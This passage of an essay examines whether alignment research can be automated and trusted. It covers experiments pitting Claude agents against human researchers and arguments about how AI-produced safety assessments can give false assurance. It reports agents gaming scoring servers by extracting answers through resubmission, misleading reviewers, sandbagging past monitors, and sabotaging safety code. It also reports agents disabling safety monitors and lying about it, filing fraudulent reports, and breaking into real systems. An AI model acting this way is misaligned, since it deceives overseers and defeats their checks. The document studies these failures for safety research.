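All these figures are about making AI more capable, though everyday alignment research needs much the same skills. OpenAI says it is building an automated researcher partly because the same system could work on alignment. It says it already has a research "intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. It also admits that it cannot assume alignment will keep pace with capabilities.

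Carlsmith thinks it very possible that capabilities research is easier to automate than alignment research, partly because its results are easier to measure. A developer can check whether a new training method raises a benchmark score, and can use that score to train AI researchers and throw out their bad ideas. Alignment researchers have no such score for situations they cannot safely test, and nobody could try again after the worst failures.

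The evidence so far suggests that AI's performance at research depends more on whether results can be measured than on whether the subject is alignment or capabilities. METR's findings are strongest for tasks with clear answers, and the AI systems that beat experienced humans at alignment research in the experiment by Chen and colleagues also had benchmarks to work against. Parts of capabilities research are hard to score too, such as deciding which of fifty promising ideas deserves scarce chips, or whether a gain in a small model will survive in a large one. High-level planning was still a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents produced in August 2026. Carlsmith takes some comfort from the fact that capabilities research shares this difficulty, since companies will pay a great deal to automate such judgements, and alignment researchers could then use the same methods.

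One reader of his essay replied that companies could make their money without solving the evaluation problem. An owner with no talent for judging research could promise an AI a reward for earning a billion dollars, payable after accountants and lawyers had spent a year looking for foul play. This arrangement fails for alignment, because an AI that had taken control could take the reward itself. The reply is convincing about the most dangerous kind of failure, but people can measure the results of much everyday alignment work, such as finding out whether a monitor catches sabotage in a controlled test. Capabilities research therefore probably has an advantage, but the size of that advantage depends on how much of alignment research turns out to be conceptual.

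Even a modest difference in the share of work that AI can speed up could matter a lot. Suppose that AI works 50 times as fast as people in both fields, but speeds up 95% of the work in capabilities research and only 80% in alignment research. Capabilities research then goes 14.5 times as fast as before, and alignment research 4.6 times as fast. If the two had been keeping pace with each other, capabilities research would now progress about three times as fast as alignment research.

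Alignment researchers may have one advantage, because many of their experiments need less computing power. They can often test an existing model, look at its internals or retrain it briefly, whereas someone with a new method for training large models has to train one to be sure the method works. If the exponent on computing power were 0.2 for alignment research (an invented figure) and 0.45 for capabilities research, ten times the labour would make alignment research 6.3 times as fast and capabilities research 3.5 times as fast. That could cancel much of alignment research's disadvantage in measurement.

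Researchers who want to know whether a safeguard works on the most capable model have to run that model, and sometimes train it. After its July shutdown, OpenAI used most of the computing power in one class of experiments on its newest models to test safety and security improvements. A safety team therefore needs some of the best chips as well as copies of AI researchers, and it must get those chips from a company that could use them to build its next product.

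Tadepalli concludes that his analysis favours regulation that restricts computing power for research. With the exponents above, halving that power would slow capabilities research by 27% and alignment research by 13% if labour stayed the same. But AI researchers also run on chips, and a company under such a limit might take chips from its safety team first.

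## How have AI researchers done against human ones?

Two experiments in 2026 compared AI and human researchers on the same alignment problems, and the AI researchers did better in both. Anthropic's staff and research fellows ran both experiments with Claude models as the AI researchers, so the company was testing its own product. A computer could score every attempt in these experiments, but AI researchers have done much worse in other recent studies that had no simple score.

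### Teaching a strong model with a weak one

In weak-to-strong supervision, a weak model teaches a stronger one, so that researchers can study how people could train AI cleverer than themselves. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an attempt to automate research on this problem. The teacher had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), and the student had four billion. The student had to learn which of two chatbot replies was better, using only the teacher's unreliable judgements.

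They measured success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

*PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (student's accuracy if trained on correct answers − teacher's accuracy)*

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time if it learned from correct answers. If the student reaches 70% by learning only from the teacher's answers, it has recovered half the gap, so its PGR is 0.5.

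Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier research, and their best result was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, a total of 800 agent-hours, and reached 0.97. In the example above, the people would have brought the student to about 65% and the agents to about 79%. Each agent proposed its own ideas, ran its own experiments and posted its findings on a shared forum. It could also send the student's predictions to a scoring server without limit.

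The agents cost about $18,000 in model use and computing, or $22 an hour for 800 hours of work. The two researchers' week may have cost about as much. If each worked eight hours a day for seven days at $150 an hour, the rate the second experiment paid its human participants, their 112 hours cost $16,800 before any computing. The comparison also favours the agents somewhat, because the two people only tuned known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and build on the people's code.

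The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On a set of maths questions, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, and told the student to choose it and ignore the teacher. On coding questions, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some trained the same method many times with different random starting values and kept the luckiest result. Others worked out the correct answers from the scoring server by changing their answer to a single test question, resubmitting, and checking whether the score went up. The team had predicted none of these tricks, and when they patched the environment the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed no more than about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the team detected and disqualified the entries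 that cheated.

Unlimited attempts at the test let even honest agents fit their methods to it, so results on new data are a fairer measure than the 0.97. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human score. The second-best scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse at coding.

The researchers then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's real training system. It gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The method had scored 0.78 on the small models, which was good but not the best result, although Anthropic calls it the most effective in its summary. Wen and colleagues tested only this one idea, and they suspect that they measured the larger model's preferences too crudely. One failed attempt is weak evidence that such methods cannot transfer to real systems, but the 0.97 does not show progress on Claude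 itself.

### Ten known faults

The August experiment by Chen and colleagues was much harder to game. For each of ten faults, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a better way to train the fault out of a small open model. The faults included sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of holding to the truth), deception, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and a search could last up to 48 hours. The agents never saw the test questions. A separate program scored the models they trained on three to five benchmarks. A monitoring AI read the code first to check that the method did not copy a stronger model or train on the benchmarks.

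A method's score on each benchmark was the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which penalises uneven results. For example, closing 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 5% on another gives an ordinary average of 42.5% but a geometric mean of 20%. Chen and colleagues also excluded any method that clearly damaged the model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

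By this measure, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, their best method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that no agent had worked towards. The methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also nearly always helped in tests with Petri, a tool that stages conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

This success depended on using several benchmarks at once. When a team worked towards only one benchmark for hidden instructions, its winning method closed 71% of the gap there. On two similar benchmarks that the team had never worked on, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other, widening the gap by 12%. Beyond a certain point, a higher score was also little evidence of a better method. On deception, the middle-ranked method did as well as the winner in the Petri conversations.

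Chen and colleagues also partly addressed the doubt about real systems. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is far better than half a point, but the agent had been working to improve its score on the same kind of audit that was then used to evaluate it. Anthropic's full training also has to address many problems besides these ten.

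Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten faults. The researchers had all worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, and for two and a half years on average. Each had up to eight hours to write a detailed proposal, which the team then carried out. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

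The people had a serious handicap because they could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, whereas the agents did so routinely. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the capability checks and scored above zero. A researcher who saw that her method had damaged the model's maths might have fixed it in an afternoon.

The agents' figure is also probably too high because it is the best of about 150 noisy scores. If 150 equally good methods each had a random error of around three points (an invented figure), the best score would on average be about eight points too high. The tests on unseen benchmarks confirm that the methods work, but they compare the methods only with the untrained model, not with the human ideas.

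Anthropic reports that, in its experiment on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and six human researchers closed 20%. The 85% is the average of the winners of several runs, while the 20% is the average of all six human proposals. The agents' best method was only about 20% better than the best human one, which is still a clear win but a much smaller one than the averages make it look.

The difference in cost is harder to dismiss. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150. The $4 covers only the use of the model, whereas the $22 in the first experiment included computing for training. If a team of five agents needs 6.4 hours to overtake the best human idea, it uses about $130 of model time, while a single human proposal could cost $1,200.

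The team found cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4%), fewer than one might expect after the first experiment. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. In ten it made training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden step (some runs did more than one of these). Only one cheating attempt reached the top three in its ranking, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. The cheating monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, and it relied partly on the agents' habit of writing down what they were doing. Anthropic warns that future models may not do so.

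### Do AI researchers need people to point the way?

The two experiments seem to give conflicting results about human guidance. Wen and colleagues ran two teams of nine agents. They gave each agent in one team a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or changing the weight of different training examples. This was the team that reached 0.97. The agents in the other team had no such directions and soon settled on a few similar ideas. That team scored a little under 0.7, almost three times the human score.

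Chen and colleagues found no such benefit. They started 30 runs from one human idea each, let the agents choose for themselves in another 30, and got about the same results from both. They also tried giving the five agents in a team five different human ideas, which is closer to what the first study did. These teams started with a wider range of methods, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts, and they finished no higher than teams without guidance.

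One reason for the difference is that Chen's unguided agents already had many human ideas, from a literature survey that four other agents had prepared for them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison therefore does not test whether human ideas help. The faults were also well studied, so good approaches had already been published. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on the same published technique. Trying different approaches gains little when the best one is already well known. In weak-to-strong supervision, however, most earlier methods scored only around 0.2, so agents that all began with the obvious idea were more likely to miss something better.

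The studies also gave different kinds of guidance, since a finished proposal fixes what an agent builds first, whereas a vague direction leaves it free to change its approach. Too much detail did harm in Wen and colleagues' study, where agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, and much worse when they started from a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. But the evidence that vague directions help comes from one team of each kind, while Chen and colleagues compared 60 runs and used a newer model. At most, the two studies together suggest that people can help by spreading agents across an unfamiliar problem, and that a ready-made method adds little when agents can test hundreds of their own.

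In both cases people had already decided what to measure. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave this task to agents, which had to build a benchmark of research tasks that was hard for AI systems but still fair. AI reviewers rejected versions that were broken or impossible. Without human guidance, the agent produced a benchmark on which its own model scored 90 out of 100. A one-sentence brief from a person lowered the score only to 84.4, while detailed instructions and a selection of sources lowered it to 43.5.

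Human guidance therefore made a large difference here, although the 90 comes from a single run in which the agent also chose its own subject. The gain was much smaller on a second benchmark, where detailed guidance lowered Claude Opus 5's score only from 90.7 to 84.4. Still, it makes sense that people help more with this task than with the search for training methods, because an agent can see from a score that its benchmark is too easy but needs judgement to decide what is worth measuring.

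### Research without a simple score

Claude Opus 4.8, the model that beat 28 researchers in August, did badly at more open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent. One paper, partly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The original authors reviewed the results as they would for a leading conference and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

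The two agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled those of the human authors. They went wrong when they had to decide what the results meant. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, and both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the design of the research, the agents added caveats but did not change it.

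Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with an OpenAI model and saw nearly all the same failures.

A larger study had a similar outcome. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, for 15 unpublished ideas that would extend their own work, along with the conditions a good paper would have to meet. Nine AI agents each wrote a paper on every idea. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed a basic integrity check. The most common problems were that the paper did not match its own code or that its numbers contradicted the experimental records. The papers were on natural science and computing, not alignment. The grading was also harsh, because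 missing one condition was enough to fail, and human papers might not always pass either.

These failures were not necessarily attempts to deceive. Kirgis and colleagues looked for misrepresented results and found no significant cases. Lee and colleagues mostly describe agents that accepted their own work too easily. One agent, for example, checked whether it had finished all its experiments using a list that omitted four of them. In alignment research, mistakes like this could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even if no AI is trying to mislead them, as Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026).

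Mathematicians have a better way to catch errors, because programs such as Lean can check their proofs. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by one of its models in October 2026, and about 45% came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI had to retract three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. AI has advanced very fast in mathematics partly because software can check proofs. Even so, Xena advises people to run some tests of their own before relying on Lean code written by an AI.

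### Who should do which part?

When people can reliably measure a fault, they should now leave most of the search for a fix to AI. AI agents try far more methods than a human team could, at a small fraction of the cost, and they already match or beat experienced people. People should spend their time choosing the problem, building the tests and examining the best-performing methods. Wen and colleagues largely agree, and expect the design of evaluations to become the main bottleneck in alignment research. They needed far less time to understand and verify the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them, but they expect verification to become harder as the ideas grow stranger.

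Designing the tests takes skill. In one of Chen and colleagues' larger runs, on a model with 32 billion parameters, the highest-scoring attempt got 48 points but made the model refuse harmless requests. The best attempt without this fault got less than 22. The researchers had foreseen this shortcut and written a check for it before the run. Without that check, they would have chosen a less helpful model and thought it much safer. Wen and colleagues did not foresee how their agents would cheat and found out only afterwards.

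This arrangement doesn't help with faults that nobody can measure yet. Chen and colleagues point out that some faults are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and that others may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days. Testing each remedy would then be slow and expensive, so the agents could no longer try hundreds of them. If people have to do all the judging here, their speed will soon limit the whole field's progress, as the speed-up formula implies.

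AI might also take over some of the judging. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents consulted AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could one day train agents to judge research that has no clear score. Newer models are also becoming more careful. None of Claude Opus 4.8's 15 papers passed the integrity check in *Into the Unknown*, while four of Claude Opus 5.5's and 11 of GPT-6 Astra's did. GPT-6 Astra also did the grading, which may have helped it, and even its papers never met all of the scientists' conditions.

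## Can alignment research done by AI be trusted?

An AI doing research can mislead people by mistake or on purpose. Most failures in open-ended research so far look like mistakes, which better motives would not prevent.

### Judging the work and judging the worker

Examining research (output-focused evaluation) and examining whoever produced it (process-focused evaluation) depend on each other. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who hears a detailed, consistent alibi and believes it partly because he doubts that this suspect could make up anything so good. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be very weak evidence. Likewise, a convincing paper is better evidence when its author could not easily have produced a convincing fake.

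People know less about an AI's motives than a colleague's, so they have to examine its work more closely. They also train AI on their own verdicts, so it can learn to exploit any weakness in their judgement. It may learn to tell evaluators what they already believe, or to cheat on whatever measure they use (reward hacking). Evaluators may be unable to judge some results at all.

AI can help people examine the work, an approach known as scalable oversight. One AI might break a long argument into steps small enough for a person to check, or two AIs might argue opposite sides before a human judge. People can also pay for a few very careful evaluations and train a cheaper AI to imitate them. Nobody knows the limits of these methods. Carlsmith doubts that online gig workers could assess a new result in string theory, even if they received it in pieces and heard AI systems debate it. But he adds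 that an alignment MVP only has to match top human experts, and people can assess work at that level much more easily than the work of a superintelligence.

Another option is to study the AI that does the research. Suppose people can grade answers to problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not at the third. They can train an AI on level one and test whether its work is equally sound on level two, which gives some evidence of how it will behave on level three. They can also examine its internals for signs of its motives. If they could establish that an AI was trying its hardest to do good research, they could put more trust in papers they did not fully understand.

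### What kinds of research can people judge?

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. For some research, they only have to check whether a number improved. Capabilities research has many such numbers, and alignment research has some, such as how often a model cheats or how much a strong model learns from a weak teacher. In what he calls normal science, people also have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its result means. They have a good record at this in physics and biology because they can correct their ideas with new data and check one another's mathematics. In conceptual research they can do neither, so they have to rely on thinking and argument.

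This classification doesn't depend on how deep an idea is. Carlsmith doesn't count Einstein's relativity as conceptual research, even though it was a major conceptual breakthrough, because other physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions.

He thinks much of alignment research is normal science. In one experiment he cites, researchers trained models to write insecure code and found that the models became misaligned in other ways too. In another, researchers penalised a model for writing down its intention to cheat, and it kept cheating but stopped writing the intention down. The conceptual part of the research includes describing dangers that no system can yet demonstrate, working out what it means for a system to have goals, and writing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

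Carlsmith expects that getting all the way to superintelligence will take a lot of conceptual research. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build an alignment MVP without major conceptual advances, much as they could build an AI physicist without first doing much physics. He accepts that someone would still have to combine evidence from many different experiments to judge whether the MVP is safe, and that this is partly conceptual work.

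His plan is therefore to automate the empirical research first and use it to find out when AI can be trusted with the rest. For example, developers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce those results with the AI's help. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which kind of assistance helps readers notice them. They could also have an AI forecast events that happened after its training data ended. Large numbers of AIs could run such experiments, invent better ones, and record how models behave in far more situations than psychologists could arrange for human subjects.

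All these tests need questions with known answers. Carlsmith concedes that such questions are harder to find in the subjects most like conceptual alignment research, where experts disagree even about what good work looks like. A method that helps readers find planted mistakes may also work less well on mistakes that everyone makes, including the test's designers.

### How honest research could give false assurance

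Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) attack this kind of plan in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They grant that the first AI researchers are not scheming, and set aside the risk that people and AI together find no solution and know it. They argue that the plan could still end with people deploying a misaligned AI in the belief that it is safe:

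1. Before each new AI goes into use, the research has to yield an estimate of the probability that it is scheming. The estimate has to be low, and it also has to be accurate.
2. Reaching that estimate takes judgements for which there are no clear criteria and at which people are systematically bad. Nobody can safely give a very capable AI a real chance to do harm and see what happens. Researchers have to measure substitutes, such as honesty in a test, and decide how much these prove. Then they have to combine many results that partly depend on the same assumptions.
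3. AI researchers that learn from flawed human judgements will make mistakes that people tend to miss, so their work will contain systematic errors that nobody has noticed.
4. In most fields later work exposes such errors. In alignment, people may discover the error only when the misaligned AI is already in use.
5. AI researchers therefore have to make these judgements well the first time, and there is no reliable way yet to train them to do so.

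Human researchers face the same difficult judgements, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why mistakes in AI research would be harder to catch. The most important is that training teaches an AI to produce whatever evaluators approve of, so the mistakes that remain in its work are mostly the ones evaluators overlook. Human researchers also want approval, but they have not been trained to get it through millions of adjustments to their brains.

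AI systems also make mistakes that no person would make, and reviewers may not think to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI that names a test file "scheming_test", which would reveal to the model being tested what the researchers are looking for. The name is easy to change once somebody notices it, but less obvious clues could have the same effect in places where a human reviewer would never look.

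Copies of one AI share their training and therefore many of their mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between people. AI would also produce far more research, so reviewers would have to work faster and would find it harder to trace how one study depends on another. If a solution for superintelligence rested on arguments that people cannot follow, as it might, they could not find an error even with unlimited time.

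These reasons are not equally strong at every stage. People should be able to follow most work at the level of a human expert, so incomprehensible arguments are mainly a problem for later systems. A developer with enough time can also produce less research and read it properly. The pressure of training is harder to avoid, and there is already evidence that difficult tasks bring out bad behaviour. When the task is impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat coding tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have finished in 29% of samples. These rates would greatly overestimate bad behaviour in everyday work, because ordinary tasks are possible. But a researcher may well unknowingly ask an AI for a proof of safety that doesn't exist.

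The damage could spread if AI agents also decide what to measure. In the weak-to-strong experiment, people designed the score and the agents tried to raise it. If agents design a score with a subtle flaw, every later study that tries to raise that score inherits the flaw.

### Ten studies with the same flaw

A safety assessment can also be wrong even when every study in it is sound. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, an AI writes ten papers, each giving evidence that its successor is not scheming. All ten assume the same theory of how AI systems behave, for instance that training selects one of the many characters a model can play. If the theory is false, all ten lose their value.

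Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose people begin by thinking it equally likely that the new model is safe or scheming. If the theory is true, a study reassures them about 90% of safe models and 30% of schemers, so each reassuring result triples the odds that the model is safe. If the theory is false, a study reassures them about 90% of models of either kind and so tells them nothing. With *n* reassuring studies and a probability *h* that the shared theory is false,

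*odds that the model is safe = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) × (1/3)^n)*

| Reassuring studies | Chance of scheming if the theory is certainly true | Chance of scheming if the theory is 10% likely to be false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 9% |
| 100 | practically zero | 9% |

After the ten studies, the chance that the model is scheming is one in eleven (about 9%), not the one in 59,000 that would follow if the studies were independent. Another ninety studies of the same kind would not change it. An eleventh study of equal strength that does not rely on the theory would reduce it to about 3%. Testing the theory until it is only 1% likely to be false would reduce the chance of scheming to about 1%, with no further studies of the model.

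In reality nobody knows *h*, and the researchers may not realise that they share an assumption. The assumption might also hold for every existing model but fail when a new one learns to manipulate its own training, making all ten papers worthless at once. People could simplify the problem by asking an AI to pick out the few most important papers, but then they would have to trust its choice.

Bowkis and colleagues describe two ways to train AI to make these judgements well. Developers could train it on related tasks that people can mark and rely on the skill to carry over, or use scalable oversight to improve the marking of the difficult tasks. Neither approach is ready yet. The first needs a much better theory of how AI systems generalise, because developers cannot confirm that a skill has carried over to a task they cannot mark. In the second, splitting up a safety assessment helps only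 if people can judge the pieces more reliably than the whole, and existing methods have no good way to recombine the pieces when their uncertainties are linked.

They propose experiments on both problems. One is to give non-experts a task that experts can mark, and see which forms of AI help them reach the right answer. Another is to have AIs continue research projects that humans have finished but the AIs have never seen. One team could direct an AI to hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team could try to find them with AI help. AIs could also condense a large body of work into a few new studies, chosen so that another AI can predict the original conclusions from them. People would then have less to read and fewer hidden connections to worry about.

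Carlsmith wants AI researchers to run some of the same experiments. He and Bowkis's group disagree mainly about whether the results could justify trust in cases where nobody can mark the work. Bowkis and colleagues have the better argument here, since good behaviour on levels one and two only indicates what happens on level three, and the final safety assessment is the task where a wrong guess does the most harm. But much of their argument also applies to human research. If people are systematically bad at these judgements, an all-human field will also produce false assurance, although perhaps less often and more slowly. The argument supports human researchers over AI only to the extent that the five reasons hold. It is a stronger argument for taking more time, whoever does the work, because somebody has to find and test the shared assumptions.

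### If the AI has aims of its own

Alignment research done by AI is harder to trust if the AI is scheming. It could sabotage the work by making a dangerous successor look safe or by hiding a flaw in a safeguard. When mistakes are honest, people can check a random sample of the work closely and estimate how much of the rest is wrong. A saboteur would try to keep its errors out of whatever people check well, so a sample without errors would be much weaker evidence that the rest is sound.

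Experimental evidence suggests that training can produce this behaviour by accident. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports on an Anthropic study of a model that had learned to cheat on its training tasks. When researchers let it work on the code of their own safety project, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases, in ways that would have made cheating and other misalignment harder to detect. It also pretended to be aligned, though nobody had trained it to do either. The model was experimental, so the 12% figure does not describe Anthropic's products.

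A schemer could also deliberately do worse research than it is capable of (sandbagging). Review would not solve this, because even a perfect reviewer can only judge the research that exists. Sandbagging would mainly waste time. A developer might get a year's pause, use it to run AI researchers that make little progress, and conclude that the problem is harder than it is. Meanwhile, the AI could work on capabilities as well as it can. Success in automating other sciences would also be less reassuring, because a schemer might behave well in those fields and badly in alignment.

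Current models may already be able to sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly on tests. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra can do this without being caught, even by monitors designed to detect it. OpenAI prompted the model to sandbag, so the result is evidence that it can, but not that it would do so unprompted.

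Misalignment could also pass from one generation of AI to the next. On the AI-labour path, each AI helps to train its successor and to judge whether that successor is safe. Developers already use models extensively to grade other models' work during training. A scheming model could reward its own faults in the next model or vouch for a successor that shares its aims. A model could also pass on misalignment unintentionally, since a careless grader that rewards cheating will teach the next model to cheat. Charnock and colleagues expect the danger to grow as fewer people check the work.

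A small risk in each generation of models adds up. If each generation has a 5% chance of producing a schemer that passes assessment, the chance that this happens at least once in ten generations is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A single schemer could undermine the assessment of all later models, because it would help to assess them.

Carlsmith describes three ways in which developers might still get useful alignment research from AI.

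**Scheming might not arise.** In April 2025, he thought the models of the time were quite unlikely to be scheming. If AI systems reached expert level soon, they would probably resemble those models. Alignment research may also not require the dangerous traits, since an AI can finish a well-defined experiment without caring about the distant future or knowing much about its own situation. Some people argue that any AI capable of serious science will reflect on what it really wants and find that this differs from what people want. If mathematics counts as serious science, their argument implies that the AI that wrote OpenAI's 722 mathematics papers should already be a schemer.

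**Developers might detect and prevent the wrong motives in AI systems.** They can study how models behave and how they work internally, and change the training that produces these motives. AI systems much less capable than an alignment MVP could do part of this work.

**Developers might use only work that they can check without trusting the AI.** They would assume that the AI could be scheming and keep it away from anything it could use to do serious damage. Carlsmith finds this option frightening and thinks that developers heading for it should first look for another plan, such as more restraint. If they do use it, he thinks they should aim to get enough research out of the AI to rule out scheming in later systems.

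This last option works much better for experiments and proofs than for conceptual research, and better for evidence of danger than for evidence of safety. When an AI finds a situation in which a model misbehaves, people can recreate the situation and observe the result, but they have no comparable way to confirm that a model would never misbehave. So even untrusted AIs could supply evidence that developers need to slow down.

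### What AI systems did in 2026

In an independent investigation, METR (2026) found that OpenAI agents carried out a coordinated attack lasting several days in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI has since published cases of misbehaviour by its models, and had listed 19 by mid-October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most of them happened in May or June, and OpenAI took months to discover or disclose them.

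In one of the cases, an agent downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website that had refused its request, though it repeatedly questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. The AI grader did not consistently treat the behaviour as a problem, and marked some of the resulting answers correct. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had already argued that OpenAI's training may have rewarded successful cheating in this way, because a scoring program that fails to detect cheating still rewards it, which makes further cheating more likely.

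Other cases are closer to research misconduct. OpenAI published its first six reports on 16 September, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Constantin (2026) reports in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* that they include models that hid mistakes and made up data. On 6 October, a model that OpenAI used as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about its evaluation findings. Alignment research done by AI would depend on such reports being accurate.

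In two further cases, from 3 and 6 October, agents doing routine coding jobs disabled or weakened the systems meant to catch misbehaviour. One of the agents then told a human programmer that it had not done so. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation and could not say whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tending to evade oversight. The distinction matters because clearer instructions could correct an over-eager agent, whereas an agent that wants to avoid oversight might only become more careful.

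METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases from across the industry in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both went beyond its task and acted deceptively. These counts don't measure how often agents misbehave, because the list includes only cases that someone noticed and documented.

The most thorough published investigation covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that none of this was real. In July, when Anthropic knew of only three of the incidents, it described those three as closer to operational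 failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation.

Anthropic later changed its mind after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in the exercise with different evidence. Stronger signs that the internet was real made little difference to what the model did, and only unmistakable proof made it stop. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding work were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to carry on. It also admitted that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

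For alignment research, this biased reasoning may be a bigger worry than the break-ins. An AI trying to finish its task could similarly read an ambiguous experiment as a success and write a sincere-looking justification. The behaviour resembles that of the agents that accepted their own weak papers, but with more serious consequences. It was not sabotage, since Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to evade oversight.

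The investigation also shows an advantage of AI researchers over human ones. Anthropic could repeatedly return the model to the moment before its mistake, change the evidence and see whether it made the mistake again, which is impossible with a human scientist. Anthropic learned something this way that reading the model's reasoning had not revealed, but only after the damage was done. Its tests before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

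When Anthropic recreated the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true. Anthropic therefore can't say how they would behave if the danger were real.

### Why the tests miss things

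AISI points out that testing a model's alignment, meaning whether it will misbehave when it gets the opportunity, is a much harder scientific problem than testing what it can do. Researchers have to guess which opportunities matter. Anthropic had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real, so it could not foresee what its models would do in one.

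Charnock and colleagues describe a more direct failure, in which Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in a model the company had deliberately trained on tasks that rewarded cheating. The model, nicknamed Hacker-Opus, had become strongly inclined to join in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. The researchers knew what they had done to the model, but a developer whose training had the same effect by accident would have seen the same reassuring results.

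Scheming is harder to detect if only the finished model is tested. Scheming-related behaviour can increase during training and then become hidden because the model stops writing its reasoning down or learns to phrase it innocently. Models also become better at detecting tests, and good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model has detected the test. During one stage of training for OpenAI's o3, the rate at which the model mentioned that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to more than 20%.

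Researchers can't yet avoid the problem by reading a model's motives directly. In 2025, Carlsmith hoped that large amounts of automated interpretability research would help people decide which AI systems to trust, but he was unsure how much it would help. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5 after the break-in, it found only weak evidence that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or overstated its confidence.

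Charnock and colleagues want independent evaluators to work inside AI companies with employee-level access, to examine models throughout training and judge whether today's alignment methods will work on the next models. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have accepted such arrangements in principle. Outsiders would have different blind spots from the developer, so if they agreed with its findings, that would be stronger evidence than another study by the same team. They would still have a lot to read. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had about 1,300 agent transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to analyse. They spent roughly $400,000 on AI agents to help, and those agents were often unreliable.

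## Can people be made much better at research, and how long would it take?

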